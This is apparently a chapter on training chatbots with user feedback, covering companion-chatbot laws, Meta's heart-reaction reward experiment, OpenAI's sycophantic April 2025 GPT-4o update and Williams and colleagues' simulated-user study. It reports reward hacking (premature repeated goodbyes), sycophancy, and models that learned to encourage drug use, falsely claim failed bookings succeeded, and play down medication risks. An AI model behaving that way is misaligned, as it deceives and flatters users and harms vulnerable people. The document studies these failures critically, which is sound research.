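Chai chose to publish its labels and data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots. It doesn't require companies to disclose what they train on, or whether a reward model selects their chatbots' replies to keep people talking. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and publish their procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

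At least every three hours, a company must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. That interval is very long compared with the roughly one minute that a manipulative farewell adds to a conversation.

*SB 243*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier, stricter draft of the bill. That draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law. It would have come close to prohibiting what Chai described, since Chai built its reward model to increase usage.

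Oregon and Washington brought back parts of the idea in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, which Gluck (2026) compares in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. For minors, Oregon's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from using variable rewards or affirmations that maximise engagement, and from expressing loneliness or abandonment when a user wants to leave. Washington's list is longer and includes excessive praise meant to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support and statements that discourage breaks. Oregon's law also requires companies to prevent a companion from misrepresenting its training data to a minor, although this doesn't oblige them to volunteer the information.

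California passed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that it sets time limits for minors and requires companies to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. New York followed on 28 October with a law that prohibits 12 broad categories of chatbot behaviour towards minors from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that California's new law bans emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires independent audits, while New York's leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behaviour.

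That distinction is especially hard to make for a trained model. Oregon's and Washington's rules apply to what the chatbot says or does, not to the reward used to train it. A company could keep selecting replies that prolong conversations while filtering out the forbidden kinds, and the reward model would then favour whatever else kept people talking. Auditors could detect this more easily if they saw the training labels than if they only read conversations.

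The restrictions on engagement tactics also protect only minors. Everyone in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment was an adult, so these rules wouldn't stop an app from using the same lines on them, though general consumer-protection law might.

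## Heart reactions in Meta's AI assistant

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. Han and colleagues trained the assistant to earn more hearts while still rewarding it for answers that annotators would consider helpful and safe. They report the effects on hearts, helpfulness and safety.

### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing one often begins with "vibes". To check the link, they compared the feedback new users gave on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each person sent.

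People whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the rate of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 30% of new users stay, 8% higher odds means 31.6% stay.

This is only a correlation. Cheerful people may leave more hearts and also be more likely to come back, whatever the assistant writes. Ten points is also a very large difference, because only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. The best model in the live test raised that rate by 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the regression implies that this increase would raise a 30% retention rate by less than 0.005 points.

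Hearts could still indicate wider satisfaction, including among people who never leave one. Retention figures from the live test would help show whether they do, but the paper reports only hearts.

### Predicting a heart

The reward model, a version of Llama 3 8B, takes a reply and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation and estimates the probability that the user will leave a heart. Only about 1 in 1,000 replies receives one, so a model could be 99.9% accurate by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. This inflates the predicted probabilities, but the model can still rank replies.

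On later conversations, the reward model scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. This probably overstates how well it judges the replies themselves, because the topic alone can be a good clue, such as when one reply ends a conversation about a break-up and the other gives a train time. During training, the reward model compares replies to the same message, so the topic doesn't help. Meta's advertising team avoided this problem by pairing texts for the same advert, but a chat log has no such pairs.

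The researchers tested whether a model can learn to rank answers from single labelled examples. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, randomly deleted one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than a model trained on complete pairs. This is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty with hearts, which is that the kind of conversation strongly affects the label. Because the researchers deleted answers at random, the prompt gave no clue to the label.

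Training on the heart data also made the reward model penalise proper refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when the assistant declines a request. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers kept most of it and relied on a separate safety reward.

The reward model also couldn't reliably distinguish true answers from false ones. People leave hearts on factual answers only if they believe them. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

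It was much better at comparing whole chatbots. It scored answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of Meta's chat model, none of them trained to earn hearts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

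Meta could therefore use the reward model to spot an unpopular update before releasing it. The researchers recommend combining the model with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because alone it would mainly reward a positive tone. The correlation doesn't show that the scores stay accurate once a chatbot has been trained to raise them.

### Three rewards, three chatbots

Han and colleagues trained three chatbots from Llama 3 70B, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0 in one, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both from models trained on annotators' comparisons. They trained the chatbots with best-of-N and a KL penalty.

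Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the live results for hearts with the researchers' other measurements. One safety column gives the share of test prompts on which the chatbot broke the safety rules, and the other gives the share on which it refused a harmless request.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
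|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The 28% increase took the heart rate from 0.100% to 0.128%, or 280 more hearts per million replies. The reward model's average scores were 18% and 33% higher for the two chatbots trained on its scores than for the third, so it still ranked all three correctly after that training.

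The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Even the larger loss is therefore moderate, at least on average.

Safety violations rose by about 1.3 points in both chatbots trained on heart reactions. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't make violations more common, and the paper gives no margin of error for the violation figures.

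### How certain is the increase?

Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent when they calculate 95% intervals of 0.7% to 19% for the smaller increase in hearts and 19% to 37% for the larger one. But Meta randomised users, and one person may leave hearts on many replies while another never leaves any. A million prompts from 100,000 people therefore contain less information than the same number from a million people.

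Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which everyone contributes the same number of observations. The variance should be multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. The heart paper gives neither. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.05, the variance is 1.45 times as large and the standard error about 1.2 times. The p-value for the smaller increase then rises from 0.034 to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Any variance multiplier above about 1.17 would also push it past that threshold.

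The 28% increase is much more robust. Its variance would have to be about nine times as large for it to lose significance, which would require a correlation of nearly 0.9 at ten prompts per user. A few extremely heavy users could add more uncertainty than the simple formula allows for, but the paper's calculation uses exactly a million prompts per group, and the real number may have been higher.

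The doubt therefore applies mainly to the chatbot with a weight of 0.1, which the researchers considered a healthy balance. It probably earned more hearts, but the true gain could be close to zero.

### Saying goodbye too soon

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbots trained on its scores said goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a weight of 0.1, and to 2.8% with a weight of 0.3. Both heart-trained chatbots also ended their replies with a follow-up question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the original.

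In one example, a user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation. The higher-scoring reply said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot with the highest weight on hearts replied "Bye!" repeatedly. Han and colleagues found that this happened most often when a prompt was unclear. A good assistant would normally ask what the user meant, but the training had made questions less common.

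The researchers report visible reward hacking only in the chatbot with a weight of 0.3 on hearts, because the one with a lower weight didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems generous, since the lower-weight chatbot still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original and asked half as many questions. Lowering the weight reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The extra goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts that Meta measured. They made up about 2.1% of messages, so if each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would have raised the total number of hearts by about 2.1%. Farewells without the word "bye" may have added a little more.

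Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone. A sentiment classifier rated the heart-trained chatbots' replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies don't explain the gain. If users liked the tone, Meta could perhaps prevent the premature goodbyes and keep most of the extra hearts.

Chai's continuation label has the opposite bias, since it penalises even a well-timed goodbye. Neither signal shows whether the user was ready to leave.

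### Combining users' and annotators' judgments

Han and colleagues argue that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. If so, a lower helpfulness score might only mean that the assistant had moved away from the annotators' taste. That is plausible for exclamation marks but much less so for saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello, which is unhelpful by any standard. The live test counted only hearts, so it can't show whether the assistant became less helpful to users or just less suited to the annotators' taste. Asking a random sample of users to compare answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them would help show which it was.

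The annotators' rewards cover things that hearts measure badly, such as whether a refusal was justified. But adding the rewards together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The table uses invented scores and a minimum helpfulness score of 1 to show how this could work when a user says hello.

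| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Sum if hearts count only above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello! What can I do for you?" | 1.5 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| "Lovely chatting with you. Bye!" | 0.5 | 4 | 1.55 | 0.35 |

The weighted sum scores the goodbye higher than the greeting, while the conditional version does the reverse. If the user had been leaving, the goodbye would have scored higher for helpfulness and kept its reward for hearts.

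Meta's actual training gave even less protection than the weighted sum would. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so only the heart model scored replies to the prompts used for hearts. Meta relied on training with the other prompts to keep the chatbot helpful in general.

The researchers have not tested the conditional reward. It would be only as reliable as the helpfulness model, so a false answer that this model overrated could still receive the reward for hearts. It also would not help a proper refusal that got low scores for both helpfulness and hearts, so Meta would still need the safety reward.

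### A more cautious approach for Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team decided against using predicted reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper appeared nine months after the one on hearts, but its live tests ran from July 2024 to April 2025, so it is better evidence that two teams disagreed than that Meta changed its approach.

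The team aimed to increase use of the characters, which carries the risks already described for companion chatbots. The main training reward nevertheless came from annotators' comparisons, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team also trained models to predict whether users would leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation, which had performed most consistently. It used these to help select replies for the next model to imitate, but not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

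Nie and colleagues give four reasons, most of which also help explain the results of the heart experiment. Like hearts, thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Users also tended to react to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. The same habit could help explain why the heart-trained assistants asked fewer questions.

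The rate of positive reactions also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the activity without evaluating the reply. The heart model's 85% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Finally, the predictors relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

Annotators' comparisons did not prevent over-optimisation either. According to the team's reward models, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, active users' use of the characters fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and cites this failure as another reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning.

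Another of the team's experiments suggests why a chatbot might keep saying goodbye. The researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the language model copied the style of earlier turns. A chatbot that has said "bye" twice may say it a third time partly because it is copying its own earlier replies.

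Meta AI has since moved to a different family of models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, describes Muse Spark as the model that powers the assistant, and Axios reported the September release of version 1.3 in *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The figures for hearts therefore describe an older system. Han and colleagues don't say whether Meta released either heart-trained chatbot to everyone.

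### The same warmth for everybody

Training on hearts tunes one chatbot for everyone, because the reward model has no profile of the user. Among Meta AI's ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These were also the uses where hearts were most common in the training data. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gets the same chatbot, including any warmth that carries over, and may never leave a heart whether or not they like the chatbot.

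Suppose 5% of messages come from people who leave a heart on 2% of replies, and the other 95% come from people who never leave one. The overall rate is then 0.1%, the same as Meta's. If a warmer tone raises the first group's rate to 2.56%, the overall rate rises by 28%, even if everybody else finds the new tone irritating. Thumbs-down reactions might reveal some of that irritation, but the paper doesn't report how they changed in the live test.

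Hearts are too rare for a company to train a separate model for each person. It could instead adapt the chatbot to the activity, for example by using the heart-trained version for role-play and the original for spreadsheets. Han and colleagues already had a classifier that sorted prompts by use, though they used it only to analyse the results. Adapting by activity would still give everyone who wanted relationship advice the same tone, including people who would prefer a blunt answer.

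## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Meta tested chatbots trained on heart reactions with a sample of users and published the side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released to everyone a ChatGPT update trained partly on similar reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too flattering. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

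OpenAI published two accounts of what happened: a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### From candidate to rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined the promising ones. For the April update, they built many candidates with slightly different training methods and A/B tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests with some users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return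 to it daily.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each candidate before release, in what it called a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had seemed off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The difference matters because OpenAI explains its decision to release the model partly by saying the testers' objections were subjective.

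OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to weigh good A/B results against the testers' impressions, and it went with the A/B results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

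The rollback restored GG, a late-March version that OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### How a second reward can change the winner

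OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

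An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal café. One answer points out the risks and the other calls the idea brilliant. The primary reward gives the honest answer 2.0 and the flattering one 1.2. The thumbs reward, which has a weight of 0.3, gives them 1 and 3. Now suppose the new memory feature lets the flattering answer mention the user's past successes, which raises its thumbs score to 4.

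The last column uses the solution of the RLHF objective given at the start, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often.

| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.03% |
| Memory only | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.03% |
| Thumbs reward only | 2.0 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 | 1.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1 | 12% |
| Both | 2.0 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 | 1.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.4 | 73% |

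Adding memory alone makes no difference, and with the thumbs reward alone, honest answers are still more common than flattery. With both changes, flattery becomes the usual response. Each change could therefore look fine when tested separately, as OpenAI says it did. A test of the finished model could have revealed the problem, but only if it measured sycophancy.

### How certain is the cause?

OpenAI's explanation is cautious. It describes itself as an "early assessment", says each change "may have played a part", and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are much firmer. They write that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and "discovered the culprit", which was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

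The two explanations are compatible, since giving user feedback too much weight would weaken the other rewards. The reporters were also writing six months later, when the company may have known more. But neither they nor OpenAI published an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model with one component removed at a time, so it is unclear how flattering HH would have been if OpenAI had left out only the thumbs reward.

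There is good reason to doubt that the new reward was the whole cause. OpenAI introduced it in the April update, but Altman also complained about the previous update, GG. OpenAI's first post mentions thumbs data as a normal part of shaping its models, so users' reactions may already have been influencing GG in some other way. The company was also collecting another kind of feedback in much larger amounts.

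### Millions of comparisons a day

In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Much of this feedback came from users choosing between two answers. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to Schechner and colleagues.

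At only a million comparisons a day, it would take ChatGPT 48 minutes to pass InstructGPT's total of about 33,000 prompts.

LUPO avoids most of the problems with clicks and reading time because the person who wrote the prompt deliberately chooses between two responses to it. These choices are explicit feedback, as are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If such feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, implicit signals can't be the only cause.

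However, the comparisons are not curated, and a ChatGPT user may pick whichever answer looks better and carry on. Users also judge answers to their own questions. Someone who wants to open a café might enjoy reading that it is a brilliant idea, whereas a contractor rating the same answer gets no pleasure from it. This may be why training on PRISM participants' ratings of their own conversations also made models more flattering.

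There were early signs that a model could become more popular without becoming more capable. Schechner and colleagues report that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement in internal tests of science and reasoning. Users may have been rewarding flattery, or they may have liked a clearer layout or a friendlier tone. But GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

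### Do people prefer flattering answers?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, the endorsed group rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to return than the other group did (95% interval 0.33 to 0.88).

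The same people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People who don't notice that a chatbot is flattering them won't give it a thumbs-down for it, so this fault is especially hard to correct with user feedback.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so their results may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise. The experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it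 gave the most useful advice.

Two other studies suggest a limit to how much agreement people want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

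The versions differed greatly in reliability. When a simulated user argued against the versions' answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed small differences in users' ratings, but people clearly didn't rate the least reliable version much lower.

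In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that extra sycophancy could put people off. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. Instructions that made the chatbot more sycophantic widened this gap to 59 points. Participants then found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence (p < 0.10) that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as flattering as people want.

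The participants' choices also became less extreme after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, because its advice contained useful information as well as flattery. This is evidence that sycophantic answers don't always leave readers worse off. But many of the tasks were economic decisions, and people may want agreement much more when they are describing a quarrel with a friend.

If there is such a limit, training on user feedback should make a blunt chatbot more agreeable only up to that point. HH doesn't fit this prediction well, since users preferred it even though ChatGPT was probably already too sycophantic. HH may have been better in other ways, such as its use of memory. Flattery that a model learns from millions of real choices may also be more appealing than flattery written for an experiment.

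HH may also have done well in the A/B test and badly in public because users could compare notes after the release. A person whose idea ChatGPT calls brilliant can't tell from that conversation that almost anybody would get the same praise. The people who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, and they may have disliked the flattery more than most.

### Reported harms

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT reportedly told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with the chatbot, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit. By November, OpenAI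 faced five such lawsuits. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

HH is unlikely to explain most of these cases because it was available for less than a week. The reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, and Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. GG, the default before and after HH, is therefore more relevant to the later cases.

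It is also hard to tell from individual cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of its 800 million weekly users would have had one anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI made this estimate after introducing a less sycophantic model, so the figure doesn't show whether earlier versions made such problems more common.

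### Testing for sycophancy

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour would block a release even if A/B tests looked good, and that it would give more weight to testers' impressions. For some updates, it planned to let volunteers try the model first.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and made the score part of the reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, measured sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

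These are large improvements, but training against a score can teach a model to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. Outside tests offer some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that a further update on 3 October reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80% on the company's own measure.

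OpenAI kept using feedback from users. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router, which chooses whether a faster or a more careful model answers, keeps learning from users' preferences, from when they switch models, and from measured correctness. The router affects the text only by choosing which model writes it.

### OpenAI's case for return visits

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and spending less time in the product is often a good sign. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Someone who gets a blood test explained in two minutes and returns a week later with another question would be a success by this measure, but not by time spent in the app.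 OpenAI adds that people who find ChatGPT helpful are more likely to keep paying for it.

Return visits are probably a better measure than session length, for the same reasons as with companion chatbots, but they did not reveal the problem with HH. Employees told the Times that people were more likely to return to HH daily, yet OpenAI still had to withdraw it. OpenAI's first post blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, so the company might answer that daily visits during a brief test are too short-term to count. People might have tired of HH after a month, but OpenAI rolled it back too soon for anyone to find out. Even a longer test would not settle whether frequent use is good for people, which OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab also left open.

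### Growth targets and the return of user signals

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition from other companies. According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

OpenAI could have reached its growth target through faster answers or new features, without rewarding engagement in training. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, summarising an investigation by The Information, reports signs that engagement was taking precedence in the last stage of training, where developers shape how a model deals with users. One example it gives is that ChatGPT often ends an answer with several suggestions for what to do next. Some of these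 suggestions are presumably useful, and The Decoder offers no experiment linking them to a reward. By contrast, Meta's assistants trained on heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions, which suggests that a chatbot's conversational habits depend heavily on the particular signal used.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put side projects on hold for eight weeks to improve ChatGPT. One way to do this, he wrote, was "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. Internal dashboards had shown that such training significantly increased the number of daily active users.

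This plan could work if the sycophancy tests are good enough. In the café example, a penalty of 0.5 for flattery would lower the flattering answer's total from 2.4 to 1.9, below the honest answer's 2.3. The share of flattering answers would then fall from 73% to about 2%, even with the thumbs reward in place. But flattery that the grader failed to detect would go unpenalised and keep its high thumbs score, so OpenAI would have to keep improving the grader as the model changed.

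### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users wanted the warmer chatbot back, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it within days for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people. That share understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it.

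When it announced the retirement, OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI similarly wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks. That is a fair reason to listen to users, but HH showed that users' approval doesn't always reveal problems either.

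HH was an example of shared tuning because OpenAI gave everyone the same default personality. The company conceded in its first post that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. People can now choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, so OpenAI no longer has to give everyone the tone that the majority prefers.

People can want a chatbot to be warm without wanting it to agree with them. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately. Responses that endorsed people's behaviour made them surer that they were right, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how sure they were. OpenAI could therefore let people choose a friendly chatbot and still train it to tell them when their business plan is bad.

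## Simulated users and the learning of manipulation

OpenAI's accounts of its April 2025 update don't isolate the effect of user feedback. Researchers can isolate it by training one language model on feedback from another that plays the users. They can then start with a well-behaved model and know what each simulated user rewards, without harming real users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used this method five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their model learned to encourage drug use and lie about bookings because simulated users rated it highly for doing so. When only a few users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to offer it only to them.

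### Learning from single good or bad labels

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't come in pairs, so Williams and colleagues could not use DPO. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

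Like DPO, KTO needs no separate reward model. It takes an answer's reward to be:

r = log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π₀ is again the frozen starting model. KTO compares r with a baseline z, an estimate of how far training has moved the model from π₀ on average. Leaving out optional weights, the loss is:

for a good answer: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

for a bad answer: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Training therefore makes good answers more likely than the baseline and bad ones less likely. With β = 0.1, the value Williams and colleagues used, a good answer at the baseline has a loss of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.27 when r is 10 above the baseline and 0.05 when it is 30 above, so further increases in r for the same answer reduce the loss by less and less. *MR-Align* (2025) adds that KTO works well when one label is much more common than the other, as in most feedback logs.

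In each round of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The ten highest-rated conversations in each batch of 160 counted as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. KTO then updated the model on these conversations, and the updated model held new ones in the next round.

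### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit and leave out the risks |
| Booking help | A successful booking, though the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
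| Advice on risky acts | Having enjoyed the risk, such as skipping medication | Play down the danger so that more users take the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of its advice on risky acts and in its political answers, which were already quite sycophantic. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, and in the worst scenarios nearly every conversation became harmful. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make much difference. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same training.

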